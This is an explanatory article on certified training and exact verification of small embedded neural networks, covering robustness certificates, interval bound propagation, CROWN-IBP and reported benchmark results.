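# Certified training and exact verification of small embedded neural networks

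## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, alters the class that a classifier assigns to it. Researchers began looking for such proofs because a neural network can misclassify a photograph after a change too slight for a person to notice, and anyone who has the network's internals can compute that change. The proofs take a lot of computation for large networks. They look most practical for embedded models, the small networks that run on microcontrollers and other devices with little memory and power, usually in integer arithmetic.

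A robustness certificate proves that an answer is stable rather than right because, as Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Researchers can define the property "small changes to the input do not change the output", and it has become the most studied property of neural networks.

### The classifier and its attacker

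A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Between input and scores lie layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write a ReLU network with $l$ layers like this, where $W_i$ holds the weights and $b_i$ the constants:

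$$z_1 = x, \qquad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(0, \hat z_i), \qquad f(x) = \hat z_l$$

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that is very close to a natural one. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to lower the correct class's score relative to the others. This makes the search for adversarial examples fast.

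Model weights are easy to extract from many phone apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device machine learning left their models unprotected. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a later sweep that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps. Phone models often come in a compiled format that does not support gradients, but this offers little protection. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) converted such models back into a format that supports gradients, and attack success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with input perturbations a hundred times smaller.

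Weights are harder to extract from bare chips. An attacker with physical access can try to infer them from a chip's power consumption, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that recovering all of them involves difficulties that do not arise with cryptographic keys. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* likewise notes that extraction from memory and side channels often fails outside the laboratory. Still, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) points out that these devices often sit where attackers can reach them. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists adversarial examples among the abuses that follow a successful extraction, so a cautious designer assumes that attackers will obtain the weights.

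### The ball and the margin

Let $x$ be an input whose correct class is $y$, and let $f_j(x)$ be the score of class $j$. The attacker may change every input value at once, each by at most $\epsilon$, the radius. The inputs within reach form the set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

Mathematicians call this set an $\ell_\infty$ ball ("l-infinity"), after the norm that measures a change by its largest single component. Its shape is a box, which is a square for two inputs and a cube for three. On images, a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two grey levels out of 255. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With up to five permitted settings for each, the ball holds roughly $10^{2147}$ different images, which is too many to check one at a time.

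The margin of the correct class over a rival $j$ is the difference between their scores, and the network is locally robust at $x$ if every margin stays positive over the whole ball:

$$m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \text{ and all } j \ne y$$

The network is called "locally" robust because the condition concerns only the neighbourhood of one input. The condition holds exactly when the minimum of each margin over the ball is above zero.

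Without ReLUs, finding that minimum would take only simple arithmetic. For example, with two inputs and one rival class, the margin might be $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, which is 0.7 at the point (0.4, 0.6). An attacker does the most damage by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by $\epsilon$ each, which lowers the margin by $3\epsilon$. At a radius of 0.1 the margin is still 0.4, so the point is robust. At a radius of 0.3 it falls to −0.2, and (0.1, 0.9) is an adversarial example. This calculation doesn't work with ReLUs, because every ReLU that can switch between off and on inside the ball changes the formula for the margin.

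### Why a proof outlasts a test

A robustness certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because the robustness condition does not depend on the attacker. Weights, gradients, computing time and ingenuity all help a person search the ball for an adversarial example, but the search will fail if the ball contains none. The certificate covers only inputs inside the ball, so it does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on the object. It is also a statement about the mathematical network, not the integer code on a device, which may compute something slightly different.

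Testing a defence provides weaker evidence than a proof, because it shows only that particular searches failed to find an adversarial example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas a defender must show that none can. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven worked by making gradients useless, which defeats attacks that follow gradients but does not remove any adversarial examples. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

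In response, researchers began testing each defence with attacks tailored to it. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

A recent case shows how easily an attack-based test can overestimate robustness. One defence gives each real class a "dummy" twin, trains the network to assign attacked inputs to the twin, and converts the twin back to the real class in the final output. AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, pushed inputs out of the true class and into its twin, so the final answer was still correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pushed inputs away from both classes at once, and the same network's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. Breaking a defence does not always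 require a human expert now. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, agents built on that year's language models broke 37% of real-world defences on their own.

Embedded models have their own version of this trap. Rounding to 8-bit integers makes a network's output change in steps, and the gradient is zero on each step. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier study in which an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs cut a floating-point CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7% but had no effect on the 8-bit version. This result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that quantisation protects against attacks.

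Huckelberry and colleagues then sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit model, trained an ordinary floating-point copy on the answers, and computed adversarial examples on the copy. These examples reduced the original model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% at a radius of 8/255, even though the copy agreed with it on only about five predictions in six. They estimated that the queries would take between half an hour and three and a half hours on three commercial boards. Two slower attacks in the earlier study had already partly revealed this weakness, reducing accuracy further but with larger changes. The new attack worked without access to the weights, so keeping them secret is a poor substitute for robustness.

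The tested defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It seeks weights $\theta$ that minimise the average worst-case loss $L$ (a measure of how wrong the answer is),

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

and it approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps uphill in loss and pulls the input back into the ball whenever it strays out. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in this method. It gives no proof, though, because PGD may miss the true maximum.

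### Sound, exact and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the robustness condition for a given network, input and radius. It is sound if it never labels a non-robust input as robust, and only a sound verifier can produce a certificate.

A sound verifier can be exact or incomplete. An exact verifier, which much of the literature calls complete, always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier is usually much faster but computes only a lower bound on the smallest margin. If that bound is positive, the true minimum is too, so the input is robust. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the input may be non-robust or the bound may be loose.

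An attack gives an upper bound on the same minimum, because the margin at any point it tries is at least as large as the smallest margin. A point with a negative margin is a counterexample, which disproves robustness. If the verifier's lower bound is negative but the smallest margin found by the attack is positive, robustness remains undecided.

Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the known methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons. People therefore set a time limit. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that an exact verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it leaves some inputs without an answer. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it will settle more of those inputs if given more time.

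### Counting ten images

Three figures describe how a network fares on a set of test inputs. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that it classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under the attacks that someone tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at the stated radius. Suppose a test set has ten images:

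| Images | Unperturbed answer | Attack | Verifier | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | finds nothing | proof | robust |
| 6 | correct | finds nothing | no result | robust |
| 7 | correct | finds nothing | no result | not robust |
| 8 and 9 | correct | finds an adversarial example | no proof | not robust |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | not needed | does not count |

Natural accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 50%. The true robust accuracy, which is unknown at this point, is 60%. Certified accuracy can never exceed it because a sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so the certified images (1 to 5) are a subset of the robust ones (1 to 6). Empirical robust accuracy can never fall below it because an attack rules out an image only by finding an actual misclassified input. Image 7 is dangerous because it passes the current test but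 will fail when somebody writes a better attack.

Real networks show the same ordering. One network that Tjeng and colleagues examined had a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its natural accuracy was 95.82%, which fell to 88.49% under PGD at a radius of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The exact verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which lowered the figure to 85.64%. It proved 69.19% of the images robust and ran out of time on the remaining 16.45%, so the true robust accuracy is between 69.19% and 85.64%. For a different MNIST network, at a radius of 0.4, the verifier settled every image and found a true error of 48.98%, compared with the 39.22% found by PGD.

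Empirical robustness figures also depend on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at a fixed radius of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% against a single gradient step, 93.2% against forty steps of PGD, and 89.3% against a hundred steps of PGD from each of twenty starting points.

A network's certified accuracy can be far below its accuracy under attack. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at radius 2/255. It reached 88.67% natural accuracy and kept 72.41% under strong attacks, yet they list its certified accuracy as about zero because the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most of its inputs, but no one can show it. Certified training addresses this problem by training on computed bounds of the worst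 case, so that a proof is feasible afterwards.

The network might give the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball around image 10, and a verifier could then prove that it does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class, but does not show that the class is right or that nobody tampered with the input beforehand. Certified accuracy excludes certified but wrong answers because the test set has labels, whereas a device in the field has no labels to check against.

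### Easier to prove, less to spare

If the worst-case computation for exact verification grows exponentially with the number of neurons, small networks are the natural candidates for it.

Training a small network for robustness may make it less accurate. Separating the boxes of allowed perturbations around the inputs takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the inputs themselves, and a small network may not be able to represent it. Mądry and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where they started from a very small network (two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, then 64 neurons) and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD at a radius of 0.3, small networks that gained any robustness lost accuracy on natural images. Some learned to predict the same class for every input, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Because the prediction of such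 a network never changes, a verifier would certify it as robust at any radius, even though it would be right only a tenth of the time with ten equally common classes.

That experiment used adversarial training, so it does not show how certified training affects small networks. But the usual remedy is a larger network, which is the first option a microcontroller's limited memory rules out.

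## How does interval bound propagation train a provable network?

Certified training needs a lower bound on the margin that is fast enough to recalculate for every image at every training step. The bound must also have a gradient, so that training can improve it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) provides such a bound with little more than ordinary arithmetic. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, one layer at a time, until it reaches the margins. These bounds can be very loose, yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. IBP works because training can change the weights until even loose bounds are good enough for a proof.

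### Pushing a box through a layer

Suppose that each input $z_j$ of a layer lies between a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$. Together these intervals form a box with a centre and a radius in each direction:

$$\mu_j = \frac{u_j + l_j}{2}, \qquad r_j = \frac{u_j - l_j}{2}$$

At the first layer the centre is the image itself and every radius is $\epsilon$. The layer multiplies its inputs by the weights $W$ and adds the constants $b$. If we write each input as $\mu_j + d_j$, where $d_j$ is at most $r_j$ in size, then the $i$-th sum is

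$$\sum_j W_{ij}\mu_j + b_i + \sum_j W_{ij} d_j$$

Only the last term varies. It is largest when every $d_j$ has its full size and the same sign as its weight, which gives $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$. It is smallest when all those signs are reversed. The new centre and radius are therefore

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so its bounds come from applying it to both ends of the interval:

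$$l' = \max(0,\ \mu' - r'), \qquad u' = \max(0,\ \mu' + r')$$

A neuron is always on if its whole interval before the ReLU is positive, always off if the whole interval is negative, and unstable if the interval contains both positive and negative values.

The same two steps carry the box through the remaining layers. Each box contains every value that the neurons can take, so the final bounds are sound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses centres and radii because they require two matrix multiplications per layer, while lower and upper bounds require four. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

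### A proof that fails

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one rival class:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The layer rule gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
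| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| margin $m$ | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

The lower bound on the margin is −1.5, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. If both neurons are on, $h_1 + h_2$ equals $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 2. The margin's true minimum is therefore 0.5.

The bound of −1.5 comes from setting both neurons to 2 at once, which is impossible because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is −1. A box holds only a separate range for each neuron, so it doesn't record that $h_1$ and $h_2$ share their inputs. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that can occur fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the smallest box around that triangle is a square that includes (2, 2). Any smaller box would be unsound, so more careful arithmetic can't fix this.

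With inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the interval bound on the margin is $2.5 - 4\epsilon$ and the true minimum is $2.5 - 2\epsilon$. Because its bound is loose, IBP can certify this network only up to a radius of 0.625, although the network is robust up to 1.25.

### Why depth makes it worse

Each layer starts from a box that is already too large and puts a new box around the result. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, describe this as the wrapping effect. A rotated box needs a larger upright box to contain it, and the enlargement compounds from step to step. Their example is a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, with a new input of size at most $\epsilon$ each time. The layer rotates its two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so the state's length never exceeds about $4.7\epsilon$. But the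 interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, and after twenty steps their radius is about $93\epsilon$.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure the loss of precision by tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. In the example above, the true margin ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and IBP gives −1.5 to 2.5, so the tightness is 0.5.

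For a network without ReLUs, they derive both radii exactly:

$$r_{\text{best}} = \big|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\big|\,\epsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

Positive and negative contributions cancel in the first formula because it multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values. The second formula takes absolute values first, so nothing can cancel.

Random starting weights produce much cancellation, so an untrained network has very loose bounds. For two layers with $d$ neurons between them, the expected tightness is about $\sqrt{\pi/2d}$. It is 0.056 for 500 neurons, and the exact formula gives 0.31 for 16. Adding depth loosens the bounds more than adding width, because tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers. Four such layers with 500 neurons between each pair have a tightness of at most about 0.003. ReLUs change these figures somewhat,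 raising tightness by a factor of about 1.4 for two wide layers, but the trend remains. A narrow, shallow embedded model therefore starts with much tighter bounds than a large network, though it also has fewer neurons to spare.

### From bounds to a loss

Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so every margin is too. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract one score's weights from the other's and bound the margin directly. Suppose the example's margin came from the scores $f_y = 2.5 + h_1$ and $f_j = 2h_1 + h_2$. Bounded separately, $f_y$ is at least 2.5 and $f_j$ is at most 6, which gives a margin bound of −3.5. Subtracting first cancels one $h_1$, leaving $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, and restores the bound of −1.5.

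Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the margins rise. IBP training computes it from the lower bounds $\underline{m}_j(\epsilon)$ in place of the margins themselves:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j(\epsilon)}\Big)$$

No attack inside the ball can cause a loss higher than this bound. In the example, the loss is 0.08 at the centre of the box and 0.47 at the true worst point, and the interval bound is 1.70. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point PGD finds, which is 0.47 or less if PGD misses the worst point, while IBP training minimises the bound of 1.70. If training makes the lower bound on every margin positive, the calculation used for the training loss also serves as a certificate.

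Gowal and colleagues mix this with the ordinary loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ on the unperturbed image, using a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{worst}}$$

They timed one pass through the MNIST training images for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5 seconds and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds. An earlier certified method with a more elaborate bound took two minutes. All of this training runs on the developer's machine. The finished network has the same layers as before, so it needs no extra memory or time on the device. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, contrast this with randomised smoothing, which adds work every time the network classifies an input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

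### What training does to the weights

Training can raise the lower bound by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter. In the running example, the bound is loose only because $x_2$ pushes $h_1$ and $h_2$ in opposite directions. If training reduces both of its weights to zero, each hidden neuron becomes $\max(0, x_1)$, with an interval from 0 to 1, and the bound on the margin rises to $2.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$. The true minimum is still 0.5, so the proof now succeeds even though the network is no more robust.

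But the network's output no longer depends on $x_2$. At the point (0, 1) the margin used to be 1.5 and is now 2.5, the same as at (0, 0). If $x_2$ helped to separate the classes, the network can no longer use that information. IBP regularises the network by restricting training to weights for which interval arithmetic gives tight bounds, whether or not those weights suit the data.

Gowal and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. The first-layer filters of their IBP-trained models were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity and that larger models are often preferable. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable by IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so there is no such limit in principle. But the proof allows networks of any size, so it offers little help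 when memory is fixed.

### Increasing the radius gradually

Earlier researchers had trained networks on interval bounds, but the training was unstable. Gowal and colleagues made it work mainly by increasing the radius gradually. On MNIST they trained for 60,000 steps. For the first 2,000 they used a radius of zero and $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training. Over the next 10,000 they raised the radius steadily to its target and lowered $\kappa$ to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result.

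Without the gradual increase, no model trained at a radius of 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so these networks had probably learned to answer "one" every time. A constant answer has tight bounds, and it seems to be the easiest way to lower the loss when training starts from random weights that produce very wide intervals.

The target training radius can also exceed the radius the designer wants to certify. On MNIST, the best model at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the best results at test radii of 0.2 and 0.3 came from training at 0.4.

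Gowal and colleagues measured how loose the bounds still were after training by comparing them with an exact verifier, which had ten minutes per image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 91.79% with interval bounds alone and 91.95% with the exact verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. Interval bounds fail on most ordinary networks, but on these trained networks they were almost as good as an exact proof. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, probably because a smaller training box puts less pressure on the weights to make the bounds tight.

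Subtracting the weights before bounding the margin and using cross-entropy helped the smallest of the three architectures most. That network has two convolutional layers, one hidden fully connected layer and, in its CIFAR-10 version, 471,000 parameters. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the two changes together improved its certified accuracy by 5.15 percentage points over a version with neither. The larger models gained less because they had more capacity to adapt to poor bounds.

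### Making training shorter

The CIFAR-10 models needed 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training set. A run of 350 epochs with smaller batches reached a certified accuracy of only 28.30% at 8/255. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for long schedules to two problems.

One is the size of the intervals at the start. If each neuron in a layer has $n$ inputs, the layer multiplies the average interval width by

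$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average size of a weight and the factor of one half comes from the ReLUs. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose random starting weights, this gain is $\sqrt{n}/4$. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs it is about 45. A small convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 16 input channels has 144 inputs per neuron and a gain of 3, so the explosion is milder in small networks, but five such layers still widen the intervals 243 times. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ instead, which makes the gain exactly 1.

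The other problem is that IBP training switches off too many neurons. A ReLU that is off over the whole box outputs zero, so its interval has zero width, which makes switching neurons off an easy way to tighten the bounds. These dead neurons take up memory, contribute nothing to the answer and pass back no gradient that could revive them.

Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's sums to give them a stable mean and spread across a batch of images. This centres the intervals near zero and keeps a better balance between neurons that are on and off. Earlier work had left batch normalisation out of some layers. After training, it is a fixed scaling and shift that a developer can merge into the neighbouring weights, so it need not use extra memory or computation on the device.

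They also add two penalties to the loss while the radius is increasing. With $\bar\Delta_i$ as the average interval width at layer $i$, $\bar\Delta_0$ as the width at the input, $K$ as the number of hidden layers and $t$ as a tolerance between 0 and 1, the first is

$$\frac{1}{tK}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\!\Big(0,\ t - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\Big)$$

The first penalty is zero when every layer's intervals are at most $1/t$ times as wide as the input's. The second penalty compares how much the always-on and always-off neurons contribute to each layer's mean and variance, and grows when either group dominates. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target, leaving only the worst-case loss.

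They tested the parts separately on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs and five runs per setting:

| Setting | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 30.6% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 30.8% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 33.0% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 32.4% |
| The same, with the penalties but not the initialisation | 33.7% |
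| Everything | 34.4% |

Batch normalisation in every layer accounts for most of the gain. The new initialisation helped only in combination with the penalties. On its own it did slightly worse, perhaps because it shrinks the network's outputs early on, when the radius is small and training is still close to normal.

The best run reached 34.97%, compared with 31.56% for the long schedule of Gowal and colleagues, both verified with interval bounds. It took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Shi and colleagues put the older schedule at eleven hours on four cards, with a slightly different model. The shorter training time makes it practical to retrain a small model several times to find a suitable radius.

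### Why the trained boxes are tight

Training on IBP's bounds, the loosest available, can give higher certified accuracy than training on tighter ones. Jovanović and colleagues trained one MNIST network at a radius of 0.3 with several kinds of bound. IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, and four tighter methods gave between 69.8% and 83.7%. The researchers also proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if training always found the best possible weights, so the gap must come from the optimization. Some tighter bounds produce a loss that jumps as the weights change, and others produce one that is very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Gradient descent works poorly on both kinds of loss. The IBP loss is continuous and much less sensitive.

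Mao and colleagues explain what the search finds. For two layers without ReLUs, they prove that interval bounds are exact if and only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them change the output in the same direction. The running example does not meet this condition, because $x_2$ lowers the margin through $h_1$ and raises it through $h_2$. The condition is very restrictive. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the matrix that records whether each input raises or lowers each output has 100 signs, and the 19 in one row and one column determine the other 81. Few classification problems are likely to fit such a pattern exactly, which helps explain why provable networks lose accuracy.

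They also prove that IBP training moves a network towards this condition. A small gradient step that reduces the part of the loss that the box adds to the clean loss never lowers tightness. The theorem applies to networks without ReLUs and assumes that tightness is equal for every input and output. It also assumes that the interval radii respond much more strongly to weight changes than the true radii do. These are strong assumptions, so the measurements on real networks are better evidence than the proof.

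Those measurements agree with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer convolutional network in several ways and measured its tightness for very small boxes around the inputs. After adversarial training, tightness was 0.001 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255. After IBP training, it was 0.803 and 0.977. The low tightness after adversarial training explains why a network can resist attacks while a verifier fails to prove it robust. IBP training also lowered natural accuracy, from 81.2% to 63.0% at the smaller radius and from 69.3% to 42.2% at the larger.

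Narrow layers cause a further problem that training may not be able to remove. Many kinds of image data vary in only a few directions, so a network can compress them through a layer with few neurons and lose nothing, but boxes do not compress as well. Mao and colleagues show that if a linear layer compresses a large input to $k$ numbers along random directions and the next layer expands it again, the interval radius grows by a factor of about $0.64k$. For $k = 16$, the factor is about 10, and even the smallest possible box would be about three times as wide as the original. Designers of embedded models often use such bottlenecks to save memory.

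Very tight boxes do not always improve certified accuracy, however. In a series of smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the regularisation that produced them lowered both certified and natural accuracy at radii up to 0.005, or a little over one grey level. At 2/255, the four-layer network reached 57.7% certified accuracy when training propagated only a small box inside the ball, compared with 51.3% for full IBP, although its tightness was just 0.182. Mao and colleagues used an exact verifier for both figures, so the network did not have to be simple enough to certify with interval bounds alone.

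## What do CROWN-IBP and later methods add?

Interval bounds are loose because they let each neuron vary independently. A linear relaxation reduces this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs, so that opposite effects of a shared input can cancel. Researchers first used these relaxations to verify trained networks. They then tried training with them, with mixed results. The methods that now give ordinary ReLU networks their highest certified accuracy use interval bounds again, combined with adversarial attacks.

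### Two lines around a ReLU

Let $z$ be the sum that enters a ReLU, with bounds $l \le z \le u$. A neuron that is always on outputs $z$ and one that is always off outputs zero, so both are already linear. Only an unstable neuron needs a relaxation. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses it between two lines:

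$$s\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line goes through the origin, and any slope $s$ from 0 to 1 is sound. The area between this line and the ReLU is $s\,l^2/2 + (1-s)\,u^2/2$, which is smallest at $s = 0$ or $s = 1$, so CROWN uses $s = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $s = 0$ otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the adaptive slope raised the average certified radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100.

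CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces every output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every output that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear function of the sums entering that layer. Those sums are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes them, collects the coefficients and repeats the step until it reaches the input:

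$$m(x') \;\ge\; c + \sum_i g_i x'_i \;\ge\; c + \sum_i g_i x_i - \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)$$

The absolute values come last here, after the contributions along different paths have cancelled. In interval propagation they come at every layer.

In the running example both sums lie between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are

$$h_1 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1$$

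Adding the two upper bounds removes $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$. The margin is therefore at least $0.5 - x_1$, which is at least −0.5. This improves on the interval bound of −1.5 but still doesn't prove that the margin is positive, although its true minimum is 0.5. The remaining error comes from relaxing each neuron separately. At the point (1, 0), both neurons output 1, while their upper lines allow 1.5 each. With inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the linear lower bound on the margin is $2.5 - 3\epsilon$. It certifies the network up to a radius of about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for interval bounds and a true radius of 1.25. Exact verifiers remove the rest of the error by splitting unstable neurons into cases.

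CROWN needs bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw its lines. It gets them by treating each hidden layer as the output and running the whole backward procedure from there. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, the work grows as $L^2n^3$, while an ordinary pass through the network grows as $Ln^2$. The ratio is about $Ln$, or 256 for four layers of 64 neurons and more than 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024. This is acceptable for checking one image, which takes about a minute on a single processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons, but it is usually far too slow for training.

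### Intervals inside, a linear bound at the end

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided most of this computation with a hybrid called CROWN-IBP (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2019). One forward pass of interval propagation computes $l$ and $u$ for all the hidden neurons, and one backward pass of CROWN then bounds the margins. The result is sound because the two lines are valid for any interval that contains the neuron's true range, though a wider interval makes the lines looser. In the running example, the intervals for the two sums are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same −0.5 as full CROWN. In a deeper network, it usually gives a weaker bound.

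The training loss has the same form as in IBP training, with a share $\kappa$ of ordinary loss, but it uses a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin:

$$\underline{m}_j = (1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_j^{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_j^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 0.5$, the lower bound in the running example is −1. Zhang and colleagues start with $\beta = 1$ and lower it steadily to 0 while the radius increases. Training therefore relies on the linear bound early on, when the intervals are widest, and ends with interval bounds alone.

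Zhang and colleagues move away from the linear bound during training because training on linear relaxations seemed to restrict the weights too much. They tracked the weights of one small MNIST network as the radius rose to 0.3. Under an older linear-relaxation method, the second layer's weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, when the certified error also started to climb. Under CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed low. The evidence is a correlation in one network, and Zhang and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, they kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout.

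The CROWN-IBP paper also reports its largest gain there. CROWN-IBP reached 53.97% certified accuracy and 71.52% natural accuracy, compared with 44.12% and 70.16% for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues. Part of the ten-point gap in certified accuracy comes from weak verification of the older network, since an exact verifier had already proved 50.02% for it.

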